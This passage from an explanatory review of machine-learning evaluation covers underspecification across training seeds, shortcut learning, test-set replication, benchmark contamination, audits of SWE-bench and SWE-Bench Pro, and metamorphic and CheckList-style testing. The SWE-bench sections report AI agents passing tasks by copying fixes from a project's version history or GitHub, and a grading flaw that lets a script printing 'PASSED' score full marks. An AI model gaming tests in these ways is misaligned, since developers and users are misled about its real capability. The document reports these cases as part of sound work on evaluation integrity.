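Early case counts therefore determine the growth rate, β − 1/*D*, but not β or *D* separately. The growth rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and *D* = 5 and when β = 0.35 and *D* = 20. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but at the peak the first has 23% of the population infected at the same time and the second has 58%. More early case counts would hardly help distinguish them. The forecaster needs other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

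Nobody can write down *F*\* for a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sample from it. They retrain a network many times, each time with a new seed, confirm that the held-out scores barely differ, and run stress tests on every copy. Then they check whether the stress-test scores vary much more than the held-out scores, whether the held-out scores predict the stress-test scores, and whether the differences between copies are too systematic to be chance.

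For images, they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, 30 times. The stress tests included damaged versions of the ImageNet test photographs. Spread here means the standard deviation in accuracy between trained copies of the same network, in percentage points.

| Test photographs | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
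|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones.

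The medical results are more mixed. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of the retina network from the first section. The copies differed more on the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set, which is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.007). Two copies had predicted probabilities that were about equally accurate on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed in accuracy on the fifth. The evidence from ten copies of the skin network is weak. Accuracy varied more than expected by chance for one of four skin types (*p* = 0.03), but four tests would produce at least one result that strong about 11% of the time by chance alone.

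The team trained the language model BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on each task, producing 100 copies per task. In one task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. All 100 copies scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes when the sentences share most of their words, which fails for "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The copies' scores varied much more on a stress test built to defeat this shortcut, and their rank on the main test barely predicted their rank on the stress test (a correlation of 0.07).

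The copies of BERT also varied in how they associated jobs with gender. Their ratings of how similar two sentences are correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between their gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. This correlation was at most slightly higher in the more accurate copies, so a developer could have had an accurate model without the stronger stereotypes.

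The last case is a network that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals take routine blood samples in the morning, and patients who need closer watching have extra samples at other times. A network can therefore learn from the time of a test as well as its result, but the time will stop being useful if the hospital changes its rounds. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, with five seeds for each of three designs. Their scores on the ordinary test set ranged only from 34.6 to 36.6 on a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms. When the team shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant, the scores fell and spread out. After the shift, two networks that differed only in their seed reversed their decisions mostly for different patients or at different times.

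### When the best score requires a shortcut

In a 2020 paper, Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning, in which a network learns to do well on the usual test data in a way its developers didn't intend. This can happen for two reasons, which call for different remedies.

The surgical ink in photographs of skin lesions is a case of structural conflict. A doctor who marks a lesion as suspicious may know things that the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's history. The ink then carries information about the diagnosis that the rest of the image lacks. A network that doesn't use the ink must score lower on the test set than one that does. The network the clinic needs is therefore not in *F*\*, and every well-trained copy will use the ink, whatever its seed.

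When a task is underspecified, the right network is among those that fit the data, but training may not find it. Teney and colleagues give the example of photographs that show birds in natural settings and cars in cities. A network can label them correctly from the shape of the object or from the background. Both methods score well, and nothing in the data favours shape, which would still allow the network to recognise a bird in a street.

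Retraining with new seeds helps tell the two apart, since a structural conflict should produce the same defect in every copy. But a shared defect doesn't prove a conflict, because gradient descent may find the same easy shortcut every time. Removing the suspect feature is a more direct check. When D'Amour and colleagues trained the kidney network without timestamps, it scored just as well on the ordinary test, so the time of day wasn't necessary for that score.

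A developer can fix that problem by adding a requirement to the training, with little or no loss of held-out accuracy. To fix the ink problem, the developer has to change the data, for instance by photographing lesions before anyone marks them. This change will lower the score on the old test set, so a team that relies on that score will be tempted to go back to training on the marked photographs.

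### How much the seed matters

The seed explains only a small part of why image networks fail on damaged photographs. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 56 points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. For BiT on changed contrast, the figures were 40 and 1.9. In both cases, nearly all of the drop is common to all the copies. D'Amour and colleagues conjecture in reply that changing the seed explores only a small part of *F*\*, and that changing the optimiser, the batch size or the design would reveal more variety. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the 56-point drop evidence of underspecification, because a defect in every copy could equally come from something they all share.

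Two copies of a network with the same average accuracy can also disagree on individual inputs, so they may fail different users. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the spread in accuracy across copies of ResNet-50 was only 0.2 points. Yet two copies gave different answers for 51% of the photographs, up from 25% for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Some of that increase is expected because the networks make more errors on ObjectNet, and they can be wrong in many different ways.

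Pre-training on more data didn't remove the effect. BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on all four kinds of damaged photograph, but on two of them its copies varied more in accuracy than ResNet-50's did.

Newer evidence shows that the random seed has very little effect on a language model's loss. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only 0.008. The seed's effect on what the models can do is less clear. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Accuracy was consistent except in two of the 50 runs, both of which had visible spikes in their training loss. Individual answers were much less consistent. Agreement between seeds was about halfway between chance and perfect, which on four-choice questions means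 that two seeds gave the same answer roughly 62% of the time.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports less stability in larger models. Across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly, even when the training data came in the same order. The two studies probably disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a range of tasks but differed by 1.6 points on a test of grammar. The paper's new training method appeared to harm grammar slightly with one seed and improve it with another.

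None of these newer studies fully repeats the test by D'Amour and colleagues, because they mostly use ordinary benchmarks. Van der Wal and colleagues did measure gender bias and found large differences between seeds, but they attributed them to small or poorly written benchmarks. Such flaws could also explain some of the differences in stereotyping between copies of BERT. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports large effects from the seed, with a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one task, but these were in the ordinary test score, where a developer would notice them without a stress test. The models in all this work are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and training one of those ten times to vary the seed would be extremely expensive. It is reasonable to expect some underspecification in the commercial models, but these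 studies can't show how much.

### Choosing between networks with equal scores

If several networks have the same held-out score, a stress test can help a developer choose one, at least for the behaviour it measures. With ImageNet's 50,000 test photographs, sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so the 2.4-point spread in scores on pixelated images mostly reflects real differences between the networks. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of the 50 copies should reach about 25%, compared with an average of 19.7%. That gain is worth some extra training runs, but the network would still get three in four pixelated photographs wrong. With only 287 retina images, the top score could be due much more to luck, and the developer would need new images to confirm the choice.

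A copy that does best on one stress test may be only average on another. Among the 50 copies of ResNet-50, D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between accuracy on different kinds of damage, although with 50 copies they could have missed a modest one. Among the 100 copies of BERT, scores on two versions of the same stress test were usually well correlated, but scores on the test of shared words had correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on all the others. A developer who needs a model to cope with both spelling mistakes and misleading word overlap has to test for both, and may find that no copy is good at both.

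Teney and colleagues argue that developers can't use held-out accuracy to choose between models with equal scores without further assumptions, and that someone has to supply shifted validation data or knowledge of the task. To give developers better options, they train several networks together and penalise any two whose answers are sensitive to the same changes in the input. In a task with questions about photographs, this method produced three networks that gave the same answers to most training and validation questions but relied on different parts of the picture. An expert could then reject the networks that relied on the wrong parts.

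Averaging the answers of all the copies is a common way to raise held-out accuracy, but D'Amour and colleagues warn that the average may do worse on a stress test than one carefully chosen copy, because it includes the bad copies. They also conclude that a stress-test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to others with the same design. A company that retrains its model, even on the same data with the same code, has to run the stress tests again.

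## New test sets and leak checks for old benchmarks

All of these comparisons depend on the test set, and the most popular test sets are old. Thousands of researchers have tuned models against the same ImageNet photographs, and a language model may have been trained on its test questions. Either could make a model's score higher than its accuracy on new examples. Researchers can check for this by building a second test set with the same procedure and scoring the same models on both.

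### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks that had been heavily used for almost ten years. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) explains that CIFAR-10 was suitable because its creators had documented how they drew it from Tiny Images, a larger collection with finer labels. The team took new pictures from Tiny Images and matched the original mix of keywords within each class. Students had checked the original labels, so two graduate students on the team checked the new ones under the same instructions. The new CIFAR-10 test set has 2,000 images.

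For the new ImageNet test set, the team searched the photo site Flickr for pictures from about the same period and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to check them, as ImageNet's makers had done. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidates for one class, such as goldfish, and selected the ones that showed it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate the mix of selection frequencies in each original class. They then chose ten new pictures to match that mix for each of the 1,000 classes, or 10,000 in total.

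Write *S* for the old test set, *D* for its distribution, *S′* and *D′* for the new ones, and *L* for a model's error rate. The change in error then splits into three gaps:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S′*) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*)] + [*L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*)]

- The adaptivity gap, *L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*), is the effect of adaptive overfitting: developers chose and tuned models by looking at *S*, so the error on *S* is misleadingly low.
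- The distribution gap, *L*(*D*) − *L*(*D′*), arises if the new procedure produces harder or easier pictures than the old one.
- The sampling gap, *L*(*D′*) − *L*(*S′*), is luck in which new pictures the team happened to draw. With 10,000 pictures it is at most about one point, with 95% confidence.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These drops are far too large to be explained by random sampling alone.

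| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet (an early deep network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The adaptivity and distribution gaps are impossible to tell apart for a single model. Comparing many models helps, because the later ones came after more rounds of tuning on the same test set. The later models did not lose the most accuracy, and progress on the new pictures did not level off, which is evidence against tuning as the cause of the drop. The ranking barely changed, and new accuracy followed old accuracy along a straight line with a slope of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, so a one-point improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test went with an improvement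 of about 1.7 points on the new one.

It would be easy to conclude from these slopes that better models are also more robust, but slightly harder pictures are enough to explain them. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each picture has a difficulty τ, each network has a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If difficulty is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

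accuracy = Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Raising μ lowers the number in the outer brackets by the same amount for every network. Reducing that number by 0.45 lowers an accuracy of 98.4% to 95.5% and an accuracy of 85.6% to 73.0%, which almost exactly matches the CIFAR-10 results in the table. The better network loses fewer percentage points only because its accuracy starts closer to 100%.

Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every kind of adaptive overfitting. If tuning had inflated every model's score by the same amount, they would have found the same ranking and slope.

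They did show that accuracy depends heavily on which pictures are chosen. From the same Flickr pool, they built two more ImageNet test sets using pictures that more workers had selected. On the matched set, where the average selection frequency was 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points below the original. It was 3.2 points below on the set with an average frequency of 85%, and 2.1 points above on the set with an average of 93%. This 14-point range is as wide as the gap between the worst and best of the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet, even though all three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from one source.

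### Why the matched photographs were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that similar measured selection frequencies did not make the matched set about as hard as the original, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many people would select a picture. The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs. A Flickr picture with eight votes out of ten is therefore more likely than an ImageNet picture with the same votes to be an unclear one that scored well by chance.

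Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The recorded flips of these fair coins match those of the rigged ones, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

To measure the effect, the team collected 40 new votes for each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the replication, although in the first study the replication had scored slightly higher (73% against 71%). When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching on the original votes with five per picture instead of ten, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

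They then reweighted the new photographs to match the old ones' mix of selection frequencies. Using the 40 votes directly cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Forty votes give a noisy estimate, so the team also fitted a statistical model of the true frequencies, which reduced the drop to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remaining drop could be due to adaptive overfitting, some other difference between the photographs, or both. Tuning on the test set therefore probably inflated ImageNet scores by a few points at most, unless the new photographs were easier in some other way that hid a larger effect.

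### Contests with a second, hidden test set

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, gives cleaner evidence because nobody has to build a new test set to match an old one. It normally splits each contest's test data at random into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the contest, but Kaggle reveals the private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. Because a random split draws both parts from the same distribution, any difference between public and private scores beyond chance is a sign of adaptive overfitting.

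Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. In most of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points and as likely to favour the private score as the public one. Of the five contests with larger gaps, one had a split that wasn't properly random and four had very little test data, such as recordings from only seven people. Among the top tenth of entries in the four busiest contests, the public score was at most about one point higher than the private score. Large gaps were still more common than chance would predict, so there was probably some mild overfitting. The study suggests using at least 10,000 test examples as reasonable protection.

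Even a small effect can decide a close contest. In a Higgs boson detection contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

On this evidence, adaptive overfitting was a minor problem for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the large Kaggle contests. It may have added a few points to some scores, but it rarely changed which models were best. Recht and colleagues found little evidence on whether Ladder-like habits or the similarity of the models kept it small. People who use these models have more reason to worry about the distribution gap, because a slightly different selection of ordinary photographs lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

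### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on a large part of the public web, where people post and discuss benchmark questions and answers. The training data can therefore include test questions or answers, a problem called contamination that random splits can't solve. Contamination can inflate test scores much more than adaptive overfitting does, because the model may learn the answers themselves, whereas a developer who reuses a test set learns only scores.

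In an early leak check, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new word problems that people wrote to match the style and difficulty of GSM8k, then a standard benchmark. Several families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old ones. This suggests that these models had partly memorised GSM8k. The leading models of the time, now obsolete, did about equally well on both sets, so the new problems probably weren't much harder.

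Researchers can also look for contamination without writing new questions. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), cited in Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026), sorted the questions in two coding benchmarks by their similarity to text in the models' training data. Performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the most and least similar questions. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, since common programming problems are both easier and more likely to appear on the web.

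### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the project's own fix, and has to change the code to resolve the report. Hidden tests, mostly taken from the project's fix, then check that the change works and that nothing else has broken.

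The first version of SWE-bench had serious flaws. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports that Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 repairs by one system and found that the issue report contained the complete solution in 33% of cases. Another 13% of the repairs were wrong but passed the tests. To filter out flawed tasks, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, and in August 2024 it released the 500 they considered sound as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon quoted scores on it whenever they launched a model.

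OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on the benchmark 18 months later. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over details that the report never mentioned. One test imported a function by the name `get_annotation`, so a solution that called the same function anything else would fail.
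- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% figure covers only the tasks OpenAI selected because they were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If those 82 were impossible to solve from the report alone and all the others were solvable, the highest score a model could earn honestly would be about 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

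Some models had evidently seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter of that name in a later version of the software.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models about every task: its own GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 was given the original repair and could try different approaches over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each answer revealed, and in the strongest cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the task description for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini reproduced both when given little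 more than the task's identification number. This is convincing evidence that all three had trained on some of the tasks. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model could recall, so the effect on their scores is unknown.

Flawed tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't state, a capable model that picks another name fails, while a model that has memorized the original name passes. The best reported score is already so close to the highest possible without memorization that much of any further gain could come from memorization.

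### SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, whose public part has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects. Scale Labs, part of the company that made the benchmark, reported that the best models scored about 23% at launch, while most top models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Eight months later, the best score on the public part was 80.3%.

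The day after OpenAI's announcement, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported similar problems in the new benchmark, based on an audit of 100 random tasks. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient, and many barely checked the feature in question. In one task, a correct solution would fail the tests because the project's programmers had originally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark had copied their mistaken tests.

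Some AI agents passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks by looking up the answer in the project's full version history, which came with each task and included the fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported in May 2026 that the data company Datacurve had found Claude models reading the solution there. Datacurve has a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but others confirmed the problem. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June because some models had copied solutions from the history. The change raised OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

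OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers' results also cast doubt on the score of 80.3%. The engineers considered 34.1% of all tasks broken, including 9.4% where the main problem was tests that let incomplete repairs pass. Most of the remaining 24.7% had tests or instructions that could make a correct solution fail. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of those by guessing what the tests required, remembering the repair or copying it. Nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much this affected the score because, as Ganhotra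 points out, the company didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks for either benchmark.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the benchmark's tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Engineers spent 404 hours on 200 suspect tasks. Whenever they rewrote an instruction, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the repair had to solve the task from the new text alone.

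The team also made cheating harder. One leading model had copied solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and with GitHub blocked it solved only 237 of them. The new version therefore cuts off internet access and removes the version history. It also grades each solution in a fresh copy of the project. Under the old system, a script could get full marks without changing the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED".

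Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the new version, but most of these are old public tasks with better instructions or grading. Blocking the internet stops a model from looking up a repair, but the model may have memorized it during training, so memorization could still account for part of this score.

### Keeping test questions out of training

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a unique run of characters placed in a benchmark's files so that model developers can find those files and remove them from training data. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting tests posted online. The string works only if developers look for it and every copy of the question includes it. A canary string couldn't have protected SWE-bench, because the repairs were public in the original projects before the benchmark existed.

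Testers can also use tasks that appeared after a model's training data ends. LiveCodeBench dates its coding problems for this purpose, and Dan and colleagues mention two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that keep collecting new software problems. Testers need a continuing supply of new tasks because later models can train on today's. Scores from different months are also hard to compare, because a new model may do worse on a new batch of tasks if the batch is harder, as the replicated ImageNet photographs were. It is safer to run the old and new models on the same recent batch.

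Another option is to pay experts to write new tasks and keep them private. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Pigott collected 100 tasks written by practising engineers, released 24 and kept 76 private. Nearly half the tasks come with alternative, lazy or cheating solutions, to check that the grading program can tell good work from bad. OpenAI calls writing tasks privately resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

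Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could expose the faults in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read its tasks, but they can't read the internal benchmarks that companies now quote. Ganhotra cites OpenAI, which reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the test contains or how anyone vetted it. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers found, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how the benchmark's creators tried to prevent leaks. The owner of a private benchmark could publish much of this without revealing the questions.

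Private test questions can leak when the evaluator sends them to the company that runs the model. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator its model, which risks exposing trade secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot at Google DeepMind that avoids this choice. Both sides load their material into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a cloud computer that can prove which program it is running. The model answers the questions there, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the model's weights.

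OpenMined, the nonprofit whose software coordinated the pilot, gives further details in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it with its own prompts. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, so neither risked revealing anything confidential.

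The pilot is good evidence that the procedure is practical, at least for one of Google's lighter models. The procedure protects questions only once testing begins, so it can't show that a model hadn't already trained on them or on close copies. It also hides the model's answers from Google, which makes it harder for the developers to learn from any failures. Because the enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, the evaluators had to rely on the company they were testing for security.

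### Clean tests can still disagree

Even if no question has leaked, a held-out set measures performance only on its own distribution. Two of the coding benchmarks above, both designed to be hard to cheat on, give very different results for the same models.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | ExpertCrowd-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% |

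Part of the difference is deliberate, because Pigott selected tasks that current models found difficult. Memory of public repairs may also have raised the scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2. But the models' ranking changes too, with Claude Fable 5.1 two points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark and 17 points behind on the other. The two benchmarks use different projects, instructions, grading rules and software for running the models, and any of these could favour one model. A company choosing between the two models would still have to try them on its own code and check whether its maintainers would accept the results.

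## Tests that change the input in a controlled way

Collecting a new test set is slow, partly because people have to label every example. Testers can avoid much of this work by altering already labeled inputs. A slightly blurred photograph of a goldfish still shows a goldfish, so nobody has to label it again. The blur is also the only difference between the two photographs, so if the network gets only the blurred one wrong, the tester knows the blur caused the error. The cause is much harder to find with newly collected photographs, as the dispute over the ImageNet replication showed.

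### How the method works

The idea comes from software engineering, where Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* for programs whose output is hard to check. Suppose a program reports that the shortest route between two towns on a large map is 34 miles long. Checking that no shorter route exists could take as much work as finding the route. But if the map has no one-way roads, the shortest route back must be the same length, so the tester swaps the two towns and runs the program again. If the second answer is different, the program has a bug.

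The method can also find bugs when the program's first answer is correct. In another of their examples, a program looks up the number 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports that it is in sixth place. The tester then looks up its neighbours, 18 and 40, and the program can't find either of them. It skips an entry every time it moves to the upper half of the list, which didn't affect the result for 25.

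For a deep learning model, the test has four steps:

1. Choose a change that the model may meet in use, such as a typing error in a customer's message.
2. State what should happen to the answer. It may have to stay the same, become a particular new answer, or move in one direction.
3. Apply the change to many inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) calls the originals source test cases and the new versions follow-up test cases.
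4. Run the model on both versions and count how often its answers break the rule from step 2.

If the originals have labels, the tester can count wrong answers on the altered copies. Comparing the model's answer on each original with its answer on the altered copy needs no labels, but it misses any mistake the model makes on both.

### Damaged photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known test of this kind for images. Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, snow, fog, changed contrast and JPEG compression. They applied each kind of damage at five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions, all with the original label. D'Amour and colleagues used photographs from ImageNet-C to compare copies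 of ResNet-50.

Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so raw error rates for the two are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each network's errors by AlexNet's. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the error rate on damage of type *c* at severity *s*, the corruption error is

CE(*c*) = [*E*(1, *c*) + … + *E*(5, *c*)] / [*E*_AlexNet(1, *c*) + … + *E*_AlexNet(5, *c*)]

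The overall score is the average of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. Suppose a network's error on blurred photographs rises from 30% at the lowest severity to 70% at the highest, in steps of ten points, while AlexNet's rises from 50% to 90%. The totals over the five severities are 250 and 350, and dividing the first by the second gives a corruption error of 71%.

That apparent improvement in robustness may only mean that the network is better at recognising objects in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs. If that error is 24% for the newer network and 44% for AlexNet, both totals fall to 130 and the relative corruption error is 100%. The newer network starts with a lower error, but blur adds as many points to its error as to AlexNet's.

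Real networks of the time followed this pattern. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on undamaged photographs, but its average corruption error was only 23% lower, at 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in relative robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets. The later BiT still lost up to 40 points on damaged photographs in the tests by D'Amour and colleagues.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the benchmark's 15 kinds of damage. They cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur was not enough to protect a network against other types. A network trained on the benchmark's damage could therefore score well and still fail on damage the benchmark doesn't include.

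### Changes to text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the method to language models with a tool called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each. A template such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces hundreds of sentences from short lists of words. The table gives one test of each type, with the failure rate of Google's commercial service for judging whether a text is positive or negative.

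| Type of test | Example | Correct behaviour | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Positive or neutral | 90.4% |
| Invariance | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline | Same answer | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Add "You are lame." to a tweet | Score rises by no more than 0.1 | 34.6% |

Only the first type needs labels, and the template supplies them. The other two work on any collection of real tweets.

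Some of the failure rates are less serious than they look. RoBERTa, a research model with 94.8% accuracy on its ordinary test set, failed 95.4% of tests that required it to label sentences like "This aircraft is not private" as neutral. But its training examples were all either positive or negative, and Ribeiro and colleagues counted an answer as neutral only if the model gave "positive" a probability between one third and two thirds. The failures show that the model is unsuitable for neutral text, but they are weak evidence that it mishandles negation, because it also failed 81.8% of tests with neutral sentences that contained no negation.

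The better evidence for CheckList is that it helped people find bugs. The team responsible for one commercial service found many new bugs with CheckList, even though they had already tested the service extensively. In a separate study, language-model developers who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. The failure rates date from November 2019 and shouldn't be taken to describe current models.

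A model that always gives the same answer would pass every invariance test. To catch a model that ignores something important, the tester has to make a small change that alters the right answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts to edit existing test examples in this way. One example pairs two photographs with a true statement that one of them shows two similar-looking chow dogs face to face. Changing the dogs to cats or their number to three makes the statement false. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set.

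Across ten language datasets, models from 2020 did up to 25% worse on the edited examples than on the originals. One person could often produce 1,000 edited examples in about a week. Gardner and colleagues also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right. A model that is right 90% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get every example right in only 66% of sets of four (0.9⁴), so a tester should compare consistency with that figure rather than with 90%.

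Gardner and colleagues point out that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can prove that a model gets something wrong near an example, but not that it would handle edits the set doesn't include. The same is true of every test in this section.

### Rewritten maths problems

The most disputed test of this kind for language models that solve problems is *GSM-Symbolic*. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K arithmetic benchmark into templates with blanks for names and numbers. A small program computes the right answer for whatever fills the blanks. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. In another version, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

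| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant statement added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
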